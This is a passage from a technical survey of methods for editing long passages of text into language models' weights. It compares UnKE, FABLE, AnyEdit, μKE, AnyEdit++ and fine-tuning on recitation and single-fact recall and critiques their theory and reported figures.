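The gap between recitation and single facts suggests that the two may depend on different weights. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found a similar separation for facts learned in ordinary training. They looked for small sets of neurons and attention heads that a model needs for one fact in one format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice question. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but lowered accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. They warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the others unchanged. They didn't test recited passages, but if the warning also holds there, we would expect results like UnKE's.

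In FABLE, Wang and colleagues write a passage's facts and its wording into different layers. They argue that the facts should go in first, in shallow layers, so that the higher layers that produce the text can build on them.

In the first stage, FABLE trains on short questions about the passage. For the Penner passage, one would be which artists Penner has written hits for. For each question, gradient descent finds the change to the last token's state at layer 6 that produces the right answer. FABLE then spreads this change over layers 4, 5 and 6, much as MEMIT does, with losses that protect the rest of the question and a sample of unrelated texts.

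The second stage fits the passage itself by changing layer 7, as UnKE does, with one more loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{u}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{h}^{7}_{i,j} - h^{7}_{i,j} \rVert^2$$

Here $h^7_{i,j}$ is the state of token $j$ of the $i$-th short question at layer 7 after the first stage, and $\hat{h}^7_{i,j}$ is the same state after the second. The loss is meant to keep the new wording from overwriting the facts.

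FABLE needs generated question-answer pairs as well as the passage, and by default it uses five times as many pairs as were initially drawn from the passage. UnKE normally uses only the passage and one question, so a direct comparison gives FABLE more information. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by giving UnKE the same pairs. The results below are for Llama3-8B on their version of UnKEBench, part of the UnFine test set. The hit rate is the percentage of short answers that contain every key phrase.

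| Method | Recitation (ROUGE-L) | Single facts (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.69 | 5.00 |
| UnKE, passage only | 93.39 | 20.55 |
| UnKE with FABLE's question-answer pairs | 92.12 | 54.11 |
| FABLE | 97.78 | 53.31 |
| FABLE without the first stage | 94.92 | 7.56 |
| FABLE without the second stage | 9.13 | 55.04 |

In Wang and colleagues' own results, the pairs raise UnKE's hit rate on single facts from 20.55 to 54.11, marginally above FABLE's, even though UnKE puts everything into layer 7. For single facts, this contradicts their claim that the pairs improve UnKE's answers only slightly and that FABLE's gains come mainly from its design. FABLE does lead in recitation, by more than five points.

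Other tests also provide little evidence that facts belong in shallow layers. When FABLE writes them into a single layer, the hit rate is 48.33 at layer 3, 52.07 at layer 4, 51.88 at layer 5 and 53.67 at layer 6. The number of questions matters more than the choice among layers 4, 5 and 6. With only the initial set of pairs, the hit rate is 46.90. Doubling the default number of questions raises the hit rate only slightly above the default result, to 53.79, and lowers recitation by more than five points.

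Inserting the facts first makes the passage easier to learn. The search for the passage's target state reaches an average probability of 0.9 after about 10 steps, compared with about 15 without the first stage. The hit rate without that stage is very low, at 7.56, probably because of the extra loss, which preserves the model's old response to each short question when no new facts are in place.

On Qwen2.5-7B the pattern is similar but weaker, with a hit rate of 31.35 for FABLE and 12.86 for UnKE without the pairs. So even after training on dozens of questions per passage, a model can recite a passage almost perfectly and still miss most of its individual facts. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes FOVEATED, an addition to existing editors that addresses the same failure.

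### Choosing a layer without locating the fact

Deng and colleagues chose layer 7 after trying several, and Wang and colleagues kept it for other models. Trying every layer is slow, and the best one may differ between models or even between facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, first measured how much edit success drops when every fact is edited at the same layer. They edited each fact at every layer with R-ROME, a variant of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. In Llama 2, using the single layer lowered edit success by at most about one percentage point on any of five datasets. The largest drop in any model was under eight points, for Gemma 3 on a set of biographies. The layers that worked well were largely the same across datasets but were at different depths in different models.

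They then proposed a way to find such a layer without making any edits, called Layer Gradient Analysis. For a small sample of facts, it computes two gradients at each layer $L$. One is the gradient $g_L$ of the loss on the old answer, and the other is the gradient $g'_L$ of the loss on the new answer. The score of a layer is their inner product, summed over the sample, and the method picks the layer with the highest score:

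$$L^* = \arg\max_{L} \sum_{i} g_{L,i}^{T}\, g'_{L,i}$$

The justification concerns the size of the weight change. To a first approximation, the smallest change at layer $L$ that lowers the loss on the new answer by an amount $\epsilon$ has length $\epsilon / \lVert g'_L \rVert$. The inner product $\phi_L = g_L^{T} g'_L$ can't exceed $\lVert g_L \rVert \lVert g'_L \rVert$. If $G$ is the largest $\lVert g_L \rVert$ of any layer and $\phi_L$ is positive, it follows that

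$$\lVert \Delta\theta_L \rVert = \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g'_L \rVert} \le \frac{\epsilon\, G}{\phi_L}$$

A high score thus guarantees that a small change is enough. Small changes tend to do less damage elsewhere, but the bound doesn't show whether the edit carries over to new wording or to questions about single facts.

On ordinary triples, the method usually picks better layers than causal tracing does, and on GPT-2 XL it runs 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Someone who tunes the layer on edit success alone may see no difference between a good choice and a poor one. In Llama 2, choosing layers at random instead of with the method lowers edit success on zsRE by only half a point, from 96.3% to 95.8%, but lowers success on paraphrases by almost nine points. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern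 for a model that handles images and text. Across three ways of choosing layers, edit success stays between 94.8 and 96.0, while fine-grained generalisation ranges from 70.9 to 76.3.

There is less evidence for passages. Datta and colleagues used 15 UnKEBench items to choose a layer and 135 to test it, again with R-ROME. The overall score averages measures of overlap with the passage and accuracy on MMLU.

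| Model | Causal tracing | SaLEM (gradient of the new answer only) | Layer Gradient Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.252 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.384 | 0.472 | 0.364 |

The method comes first on two models and last on the newest and largest one. It wins clearly on Llama 2, but on paraphrased questions its layer has the lowest ROUGE-L of the three, 0.323 compared with 0.378 for the layer from causal tracing. The chosen layer seems to help the model recite mainly in reply to the exact editing query. The test doesn't include questions about single facts. A better layer also doesn't make up for a weak editor. On Llama 2, R-ROME reaches a BERTScore of 0.859 at the layer this method selects, whereas UnKE scores above 0.99 on the chat version of the model.

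### One matrix, one layer or two depths

For a clean triple, changing one MLP matrix is a reasonable choice, mainly because it disturbs less of the model's other knowledge. On KEBench, a set of structured facts, UnKE gave the new answer 94.3% of the time and ROME 77.9%. But accuracy on unrelated facts about the same subject was 90.4% after UnKE and 96.8% after ROME, and accuracy on facts about the object was 68.8% after UnKE and 76.8% after ROME. Disturbing less is of little use when editing in a passage, because neither ROME nor MEMIT gets the passage into the model.

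Retraining a whole layer is the simplest option that makes a model recite a long text. It is also fairly fast. Deng and colleagues ran UnKE on all of UnKEBench in 10.5 hours, compared with 27.75 hours for MEMIT, which first has to process about 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Editing 64 passages at once left recitation on the original questions intact, but ROUGE-L on paraphrases fell from 77.70 to 60.50. Retraining attention as well as the MLP adds about four points on both recitation and single facts.

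Using two depths makes sense when a model has to both recite a passage and answer questions about it, because FABLE recites better than UnKE given the same question-answer pairs and answers about as many questions. The comparison doesn't prove that depth is the cause, since FABLE also trains more layers and has the extra loss. Wang and colleagues tested only one passage at a time, so we don't know how well the two stages work after many edits. Someone who only needs short, correct answers about Elvin Penner has less reason to use both depths, because FABLE's first stage alone had the highest hit rate in the comparison, 55.04, even though the model could no longer recite the passage at all.

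## Choosing which tokens to edit

An edit's location depends on the token as well as the layer, because every token has its own hidden state at each layer. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) treats the layer and token together as the edit's location. For a triple, the usual choice is the last token of the subject. A passage may have no such subject, and it may be too long for a change at any single token to control.

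### From the subject to the end of the question

The usual choice, the last subject token, follows from left-to-right attention. The hidden state at "Space" can't include information from "Needle", so the last token of "Needle" is the first whose hidden state can cover the whole name. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation with LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens and lets every token attend to the text on both sides. In LLaDA, ROME edits succeed at least 97.5% of the time even at the first subject token. Position still matters somewhat, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds that edits to two models of this kind work best at the last subject token and succeed much less often at tokens after the subject.

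The choice of token also matters in ordinary left-to-right models. Deng and colleagues moved the edit from the subject to the last token of the question and tested ROME and MEMIT on KEBench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Subject token, original question | Subject token, paraphrase | Last question token, original question | Last question token, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
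| ROME | 77.9 | 68.4 | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT | 74.8 | 64.3 | 37.6 | 27.1 |

ROME loses almost half of its success on the original questions and about two thirds on paraphrases when it edits at the end of the question instead of the subject token. UnKE also edits at the end, but does better on the original questions than ROME or MEMIT does at the subject token, so the position isn't bad for every editor. ROME and MEMIT may do badly there partly because their usual layers suit the subject token, while causal tracing finds that the last token of the prompt matters mostly at later layers.

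With passages, the subject token is often unavailable. One AKEW edit makes Sheffield the twin city of Wellington. Its passage opens with Sheffield's industrial heritage and doesn't mention Wellington until the third sentence, so Wellington, the subject of the edit, isn't the subject of the text. One UnKEBench passage explains cone cells in answer to a question about how different animals perceive colours, and it isn't about any named person or thing. UnKE avoids this problem by editing the end of the question.

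### Why one token struggles with a long answer

An edit at the end of the question makes one hidden state responsible for the whole passage. Suppose that, after the edit, every token of a 200-token passage has a probability of 0.99 given the correct text before it. If the model samples from these probabilities, the whole passage comes out exactly with probability

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$$

or about 13% of the time. To reach 90%, each token would need a probability of about 0.9995.

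Researchers usually test edited models at a temperature close to zero, where the model almost always writes its most probable token. A probability of 0.99 is then enough for it to write the intended token. Mistakes still add up, because wherever the old continuation remains the most probable, the model departs from the passage and then continues from its own wrong text.

Even among very short answers, edits succeed less often as the answer gets longer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies MEMIT at the last subject token to new answers of one to four tokens, with 200 facts at each length. From one token to four, success falls from 98% to 89% on Llama3-8B and from 100% to 95% on Qwen2.5-7B. If success kept falling at this rate with each further token, the model would produce hardly any 200-token answers in full. This extrapolation is crude, because the facts differ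 between lengths and some tokens are much easier to predict than others.

To study longer answers, Jiang and colleagues cut texts to different lengths and edited them into Llama3-8B with MEMIT. They also used causal tracing to measure how much disturbing the input changes the probability of the output, which they call the probability shift. Longer texts had smaller shifts and fewer successful edits. Edits also failed more often on texts that the model had given a low probability before the edit, such as code and mathematical derivations. Jiang and colleagues conclude that changing one token has less influence on text further away from it.

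The measurements fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long text's probability starts close to zero and has less room to shift, regardless of attention. The number of edited tokens also can't be the only obstacle, because UnKE edits one token and still gets a model to recite passages of ordinary length.

### AnyEdit: one edit for each chunk

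Jiang and colleagues designed AnyEdit to divide the work among several tokens. It has four steps, shown here with the Elvin Penner passage.

1. **Cut the passage into chunks.** AnyEdit cuts either at the ends of sentences or after a fixed number of tokens, which is 40 for Llama3-8B and 50 for Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose that chunk $Y_1$ describes Penner as a songwriter with hits for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran, $Y_2$ covers the *Rolling Stone* interview, and $Y_3$ covers Penner's early songwriting and the Grammy.
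2. **Choose the tokens and layers.** The token to edit is the last one before each chunk. For $Y_1$ this is the end of the editing query, for $Y_2$ the end of $Y_1$, and for $Y_3$ the end of $Y_2$. The layers are 4 to 8 when AnyEdit builds on MEMIT, and layer 7 when it builds on UnKE.
3. **Find the wanted hidden states.** AnyEdit gives the model the query $X$ and the correct text of the earlier chunks. Gradient descent then looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the next chunk most probable:

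$$h'_k = h_k + \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1};\; h_k \to h_k + \delta)$$

4. **Change the weights.** MEMIT or UnKE receives all three targets together and changes the weights to produce them.

In step 3, $h_k$ is the hidden state of the token just before $Y_k$. The three tokens follow different text, so they have different keys. This avoids the worst problem with the Penner triples, where one key had to return several values.

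Splitting the passage into chunks doesn't by itself make exact recitation more likely. If each token has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the model recites a 40-token chunk exactly about 67% of the time, but five such chunks in a row only 13% of the time. AnyEdit has to raise the probability of the individual tokens, which should be easier when each $\delta$ controls fewer of them.

The method also makes later chunks depend on earlier ones. When the edited model answers the query, it reaches the token that leads to the Grammy only after writing the first two chunks. A direct question about Penner's awards doesn't contain that token, which is a likely reason AnyEdit does poorly on atomic questions.

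### Testing the argument for AnyEdit

Jiang and colleagues support these steps with information theory. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that making the passage more probable amounts to increasing the mutual information between query and passage, given the edited hidden states. For the three Penner chunks, the chain rule gives

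$$I(X;Y \mid h'_1,h'_2,h'_3) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} I(X;Y_k \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1},h'_1,h'_2,h'_3)$$

They then simplify each term so that it contains only one edited state, $h'_k$. This would let AnyEdit edit one chunk at a time without interference between the edits.

The simplification assumes that later hidden states can't affect earlier text, which is true in a left-to-right model. It also assumes that once a chunk's text is known, its hidden states add no further information. The second assumption holds in an unedited model, where the text determines the states. But an edited state also contains $\delta$, and later tokens can attend to that state. The change that produces the sentence about the two singers can therefore still affect the sentence about the Grammy.

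The derivation also drops the term $I(Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1};Y_k \mid h'_k)$ from each step, on the grounds that the query is given. But that term depends on $h'_k$, the state being optimised, so removing it can change which state is best. Without the term, the derivation reduces to the ordinary rule that a passage's probability is the product of its chunks' probabilities. The rule makes AnyEdit reasonable, but it doesn't show that the edits are independent.

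Jiang and colleagues also claim to have found an upper limit on what one-token editing can achieve, which they call the efficacy barrier. For $N$ edits, they write it as

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\!\left(P(Y_i \mid X_i) - \max_{Y' \neq Y_i} P(Y' \mid X_i)\right)$$

with all probabilities taken after the best one-token change. Each term is 1 if the new passage is the most probable output and −1 if some other text is more probable. If 90% of the edits succeed, $\eta$ is 0.8. The formula therefore defines a success score and derives no bound. It contains neither the length of the passage nor the number of edited tokens, and it would apply just as well to an edit at ten tokens.

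A real bound would require proving that no permitted $\delta$ can make a long passage the most probable output, and whether this holds would depend on how large a $\delta$ the editor permits. *μKE* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the usual cap on the size of $\delta$ raises edit success but harms locality. The theory adds little to the experimental case for editing several tokens.

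### How much AnyEdit improves recitation

The table gives Jiang and colleagues' ROUGE-L scores for Llama3-8B, with one passage edited at a time.

| Method | UnKEBench, original question | UnKEBench, paraphrase | AKEW CounterFact, original question | AKEW CounterFact, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 30.49 | 28.65 | 32.20 | 16.10 |
| MEMIT with AnyEdit | 92.96 | 85.91 | 95.87 | 46.00 |
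| UnKE | 93.33 | 78.42 | 98.37 | 32.89 |
| UnKE with AnyEdit | 99.68 | 85.75 | 99.98 | 45.31 |

With MEMIT, a model fails to recite a passage after an edit to one token but recites most of it after edits to several. With UnKE, the model already recites well after an edit to one token, so editing several gains less on the original questions and more on paraphrases. For MEMIT with AnyEdit on UnKEBench paraphrases, the paper's main results give 95.60 instead of 85.91. The correct figure is more likely 85.91, because the detailed results list 95.60 as the BERTScore.

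On AKEW, scores fall by more than half when the question is reworded. AnyEdit sets the first target state at the end of one particular query. If a paraphrase produces a different state there, the model may never write the first chunk, and so never reach the tokens that lead to the others. The paraphrases themselves probably account for some of the drop, since even the unedited model's ROUGE-L falls from 15.74 on the original questions to 5.52 on the paraphrases. This suggests that the paraphrases call for a different kind of answer.

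The gains on paraphrases also differ between research groups. For UnKE with AnyEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, Jiang and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 82.60 on UnKEBench paraphrases. Su and colleagues used the published settings and got 50.96, below the 67.00 that Jiang and colleagues report for UnKE alone. Su and colleagues suspect that fitting the original query very closely makes the edit less robust to new wording.

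Jiang and colleagues built EditEverything to test editing on longer and more varied texts. Its entries are up to 458 tokens long and cover mathematics, code, chemistry, news and poetry. They had GPT-4o generate the news and poems so that a model wouldn't have already learned them. MEMIT and AlphaEdit get much worse on targets longer than about 30 tokens, while AnyEdit stays fairly stable. The largest improvements in ROUGE-L are 60.58% for code and 52.38% for news.

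A model can score well on this test with a wrong answer. One item asks for $\log_y(x^4)$ when $\log_x(y^3)=2$. Here $y^3=x^2$, so $x^4=y^6$ and the answer is 6. The target text misapplies a rule for logarithms and arrives at 3/8. When Jiang and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B with this text, the copies edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit answered 6, while the copy edited with AnyEdit reproduced the faulty derivation and answered 3/8. AnyEdit did what the edit required, but the score measures how well the model recites the target text, not whether it can do the mathematics.

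AnyEdit adds 24.7% to the editing time on average. On UnKEBench, it raises the time per passage from 16.37 to 21.14 seconds for MEMIT and from 22.91 to 28.32 seconds for UnKE. Smaller chunks are easier to edit but require more searches, so Jiang and colleagues recommend chunks of about 40 tokens.

### μKE: fitting early edits to later text

When AnyEdit searches for the first change to the Penner query, it considers only the chunk about the singers. The later chunks also attend to that changed state. Su and colleagues make the omission explicit by working out the gradient of the loss on the whole passage. Apart from a constant factor, its part for the change $\delta_j$ before chunk $j$ is

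$$-\nabla_{\delta_j}\log P(Y_j \mid X,Y_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{i=j+1}^{K}\nabla_{\delta_j}\log P(Y_i \mid X,Y_{<i})$$

where $K$ is the number of chunks and $Y_{<j}$ is all the text before chunk $j$. AnyEdit follows the first term and ignores the sum. It does keep the earlier changes in place while it searches for later ones, so a later edit can adapt to an earlier one but not the other way round.

μKE still finds the changes in order, but fits each one to a nested series of texts: the next chunk, the next two chunks, and so on to the end. The name comes from Matryoshka dolls, which nest in the same way. For the change before chunk $i$, it minimises

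$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_i) = -\frac{1}{K-i+1}\sum_{j=i}^{K}\lambda_{i,j}\,\log P(Y_i,\dots,Y_j \mid X,Y_{<i})$$

With equal weights $\lambda$, the singers count three times in the first search for the Penner passage, the interview twice and the Grammy once. The nearest chunk counts most because no later edit can improve it.

In practice, Su and colleagues vary the weights. They take three trial steps and compare the gradient for the next chunk with the gradient for each longer text. They give more weight to longer texts whose gradients point in a different direction, because improving the next chunk helps those texts less. They also tried finding all the changes at once, which in theory handles the dependence directly, but this worked less well. They suspect the search becomes too large, especially with a cap on the length of each change.

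The next table compares the two methods when each is used with MEMIT. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the target. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The IFEval figures are for its strict version.

| Test | Llama3-8B, AnyEdit | Llama3-8B, μKE | Qwen2.5-7B, AnyEdit | Qwen2.5-7B, μKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKEBench original, BLEU | 77.91 | 90.24 | 86.86 | 96.34 |
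| UnKEBench original, ROUGE-L | 90.36 | 91.75 | 91.68 | 97.02 |
| UnKEBench paraphrase, BLEU | 66.29 | 76.72 | 64.94 | 75.44 |
| UnKEBench paraphrase, ROUGE-L | 80.51 | 77.59 | 71.47 | 75.34 |
| AKEW CounterFact paraphrase, ROUGE-L | 46.26 | 37.40 | 39.43 | 39.32 |
| IFEval | 64.21 | 63.01 | 65.56 | 60.87 |

μKE clearly improves recitation in response to the original question. Its effect on paraphrases is less certain, because on Llama3-8B BLEU rises while ROUGE-L falls. On Qwen2.5-7B it also costs almost five points on IFEval, where the unedited model scores 70.24. Each search also has to process the rest of the passage instead of one chunk.

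Some of μKE's gain over AnyEdit may come from smaller chunks. Su and colleagues used chunks of 30 tokens for Llama3-8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B with μKE, but kept AnyEdit's at 40 and 50. In a separate test where every method used 20-token chunks, μKE with varying weights was still the least affected by answer length, so the nested objective probably helps too.

A poem from EditEverything illustrates the kind of failure μKE addresses. The target is three stanzas about rain. After an AnyEdit edit, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the first line correctly, but in the second it wrote "so spread" instead of "widespread" and then continued into a different poem with four stanzas. After a μKE edit, it reproduced the target in full.

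### AnyEdit++: cutting before surprising words

μKE still cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that happens to fall. In one maths solution, this puts "since 6 is the product of" in one chunk and "2 and 3" in the next. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, instead start a new chunk at tokens to which the unedited model gives low probability. They measure this with surprisal:

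$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The method divides a passage of $L$ tokens into about $L/40$ chunks, which start at the peaks with the highest surprisal. Like AnyEdit, it edits the token just before each start. If no start falls within the first three tokens, it adds one there and drops the lowest-surprisal start among the others. In the Penner passage, a chunk might well start at Taylor Swift's name, because nothing before it makes that singer especially likely.

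Tian and colleagues describe the rule in terms of Bayesian surprise, which is how much the model's predictions change when it reads a token. They substitute surprisal because it takes less compute, but the two can differ widely. In a sentence about the Statue of Liberty, "York" has very low surprisal because it is easy to predict after "New", but reading it completely changes the model's predictions for the next word. The experiments therefore support cutting at peaks in surprisal but don't test Bayesian surprise itself.

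The theory behind AnyEdit++ has two parts. The first concerns interference between chunks, which Tian and colleagues call crosstalk. When a method like MEMIT writes several changes into one matrix, the effect on the key $k_j$ of chunk $j$ is

$$\Delta W k_j = \delta_j\,(k_j^{T}Ak_j) + \sum_{t\neq j}\delta_t\,(k_t^{T}Ak_j), \qquad A = \Big(\lambda C + \sum_i k_ik_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The first term is the change intended for this chunk. The sum consists of changes intended for other chunks, and its length is at most $\sum_{t\neq j}\lVert\delta_t\rVert\,|k_t^{T}Ak_j|$. The edits for two chunks with similar keys therefore interfere with each other, which is a milder form of the collision between triples about the same subject.

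This derivation is sound for MEMIT's update. Tian and colleagues then treat $k_t^{T}Ak_j$ as proportional to the cosine similarity of the keys, which is exact only if $A$ weights all directions equally. Their measurements are still in the expected direction. On EditEverything, chunks of the same text have an average semantic similarity of 0.509 with surprisal cuts and 0.594 with fixed cuts. The keys in Llama-3.1-8B are also less alike with surprisal cuts.

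The second part is the claim that the hidden state just before a token controls it better than any earlier state. Earlier states affect the token only through attention, which usually spreads over many tokens. Gradients in Llama-3.1-8B do become much smaller within a few tokens. But the proof assumes that attention to any one distant token is weak, and ROME relies on exceptions, as when an edit at "Needle" changes an answer several words later. AnyEdit also edits the token just before each chunk, so this part of the theory gives little reason to prefer one way of cutting the text over the other.

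The gains over AnyEdit are mostly modest. The table gives average BLEU on a version of EditEverything that also includes physics and biology, with MEMIT making the weight changes.

| Model | AnyEdit | AnyEdit++ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.64 | 75.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.30 | 50.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.81 | 85.33 |

The largest gain is for code on Llama-2-7B, from 50.78 to 70.50, while scores for biology and news on Qwen2.5-7B fall slightly. AnyEdit++ also beats AnyEdit on 300 long, step-by-step maths solutions. The main results give no separate scores for paraphrased questions, so they don't show whether better cuts make an edit less dependent on its query.

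The method adds little computation, because it needs only one pass over the text to find the peaks. However, the rule does not limit the length of a chunk. Two peaks close together produce a very short chunk, and a long predictable stretch means one edit must cover many tokens.

### Giving difficult words more weight

In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that AnyEdit's errors build up towards the end of long texts. They use overlapping windows instead of separate chunks, and place the windows closer together where the unedited model's predictions have high entropy, meaning that many next tokens are plausible. Within each window, high-entropy tokens also count more in the search. The rest of the passage gets a small weight, which serves much the same purpose as μKE's nested texts.

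In Fu and colleagues' data, names and other content words tend to have high entropy and are harder to edit, while words such as prepositions have low entropy. Weighting tokens by entropy is therefore sensible for a passage about someone obscure like Elvin Penner, but less suitable for correcting a fact that the model already predicts with confidence. Before an edit, the model is almost certain to continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so entropy is low at that point. If the edit changes the answer to "Paris", DynEdit would give that word little weight, although it is the only one that has to change. Surprisal would be high, because it depends on the probability of the new word.

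With MEMIT on Llama3-8B, DynEdit raises BLEU on UnKEBench paraphrases by 14 points over AnyEdit, to 80.30, but ROUGE-L falls from 80.51 to 78.56. Its BLEU is about one point higher on original questions and four points higher on paraphrases than the scores Su and colleagues report for μKE. The closer windows require more searches in difficult parts of the text. These tests cover single edits, whereas *ManiEdit* (2026) covers long texts edited one after another.

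Careful placement of edits may matter less for methods that train directly on the passage. Tian and colleagues added their cutting rule to FT-UKE, a fine-tuning method for unstructured edits. Without the rule, FT-UKE's average BLEU on EditEverything was 99.90 with Llama-3.1-8B and 99.52 with Qwen2.5-7B, far above AnyEdit++ with MEMIT. The rule raised each average by only 0.05.

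## Training on the passage, and why recall then depends on its context

Fine-tuning changes the weights by gradient descent until the passage itself becomes probable, without choosing a token or searching for a target hidden state. With the right settings, models trained this way can recite a passage almost perfectly. They can still fail on short questions, especially about facts from late in the passage, and there are two competing explanations for these failures.

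### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

For an editing query $x$ and a passage $y$ of $T$ tokens, fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With plain text there is no $x$, and the sum runs over the text alone. At every step, the model receives the correct earlier text $y_{<t}$, even where it would have written something else. So when it learns that Penner won a Grammy, its input already includes the sentences about the two singers and the interview, which will be missing when someone later asks about Penner's awards.

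Fine-tuning for editing usually changes one matrix, such as the second MLP matrix of a single layer. LoRA keeps every original matrix $W$ fixed and trains an addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. In Llama3-8B, the second MLP matrix of a layer has about 58.7 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have about 147,000 at $r=8$. AdaLoRA, a variant, gives a higher rank to the matrices that matter most for the new text.

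### Why fine-tuning looked useless for passages

Early results for fine-tuning on passages were poor. On UnKEBench, Jiang and colleagues reported a BERTScore of 40.31 for a fine-tuned Llama3-8B, compared with 63.18 for the unedited model. Fine-tuning made the output less like the passage, so it had probably damaged the model. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, suspected that the training settings caused the poor results and varied four of them: which predictions count towards the loss, how many layers are changed, whether attention or the MLP is changed, and whether the training text uses the model's chat template.

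The older baseline, FT-L, trains only the model's prediction at the last token of the prompt. That may be enough for a one-word answer, but a 150-token passage requires 150 predictions. The table gives ROUGE-L on AKEW for Llama3-8B, with the chat template used in every row.

| Predictions in the loss | Layers | Weights trained | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | One | MLP | 12.19 | 10.92 |
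| Whole passage | One | MLP | 99.99 | 65.51 |
| Whole passage | One | Attention | 99.98 | 65.96 |
| Whole passage | One | Both | 100.00 | 54.35 |
| Whole passage | All | MLP | 13.45 | 13.03 |

Extending the loss to the whole passage is enough to make a model that had failed to recite it do so almost perfectly. Training attention works as well as training the MLP, which fits the earlier evidence that we can infer little from a successful edit about where facts are stored. Training the MLP in every layer ruins the model, perhaps because, at the same learning rate, the combined change is too large.

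The chat template matters too, though how much is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues report that without it, AdaLoRA's ROUGE-L on paraphrases falls from 75.18 to 33.14. They also report that fine-tuning's overall score falls by 28 points, but the row containing that result is probably a copying error, because all eight of its numbers are identical to AlphaEdit's results for a different model on a different test set.

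The resulting recipe, FT-UKE, trains one MLP matrix in one layer on every token of the passage, using the chat template. With Llama3-8B, it scores 97.07 ROUGE-L on UnKEBench paraphrases, compared with 79.28 for UnKE and 77.62 for AnyEdit. Its performance also drops less when many passages are edited in together. The next table gives ROUGE-L on AKEW for Llama3-8B, with the score for the original question first and the paraphrase second.

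| Passages edited together | FT-UKE | AdaLoRA | UnKE | AnyEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99 / 65.51 | 100.00 / 75.18 | 97.97 / 34.14 | 99.99 / 43.33 |
| 10 | 99.76 / 63.03 | 67.61 / 26.52 | 98.31 / 32.69 | 99.78 / 39.02 |
| 50 | 99.72 / 50.27 | 47.43 / 29.10 | 97.90 / 28.51 | 48.76 / 31.84 |
| 100 | 99.73 / 49.16 | 23.50 / 18.04 | 75.38 / 25.58 | 45.34 / 31.40 |

AdaLoRA works best for a single passage but worst for a hundred. FT-UKE reproduces the original passages almost perfectly at every batch size, though its score on paraphrases falls by a quarter as batches grow. Xiong and colleagues report that FT-UKE's average lead over the best existing passage editor is 6.78 points for single edits and 10.80 points for batches of 100, on a score that also covers new locality tests. The lead doesn't grow steadily, since their detailed results put it at about 7 points for ten passages and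 6.5 for fifty.

All of these scores measure recitation. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* tests a nearly identical form of fine-tuning and adds short questions about single facts. On Llama 3.1, the edited model's ROUGE-L score is 100.0 on the original query and 96.6 on its paraphrase, but its short answers contain only 34.8% of the key phrases.

### Recall falls along the passage

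Zhou and colleagues found that models recall an answer less well when it appears later in the training passage. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on AKEW's passages as plain text, using fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaLoRA, and grouped the test questions by where the answer appears in the passage. From the first position to the last, ROUGE fell by up to 56.0% and BERTScore by up to 38.3%. Scores declined with every training method, in both models, and whether the test used unfinished sentences or ordinary questions.

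They call the cause context reliance. On this view, the model has learned the facts that come late in the passage but can recall them only after the text that preceded them in training. One passage, about the French actress Blanchette Brunoy, says "Born in 1915, Brunoy began her acting career in the 1930s". After fine-tuning, Llama3-8B completed the prompt "Brunoy began her acting career in" with "the 1990s". The prompt repeats the passage word for word from Brunoy's name onwards but omits the text before it.

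An edited model may also try to write the missing text itself. Another passage gives the biologist Kalevi Kull's place and date of birth, then mentions a birth certificate from the Florentia City Hall. When asked when Kull was born, the fine-tuned model began with the birth certificate and repeated itself without reaching the date, although it had included the date in its answer when asked where he was born.

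Zhou and colleagues tested the explanation by putting the preceding text back into the prompt, after making sure it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer, which had dropped sharply for later facts, recovered almost completely. So the edit does leave something in the weights that the right context can bring out. But some of the recovery may come from guessing, because related text makes an answer easier to guess even for a model that never saw the edit. Giving the unedited model the same prompts would show how much.

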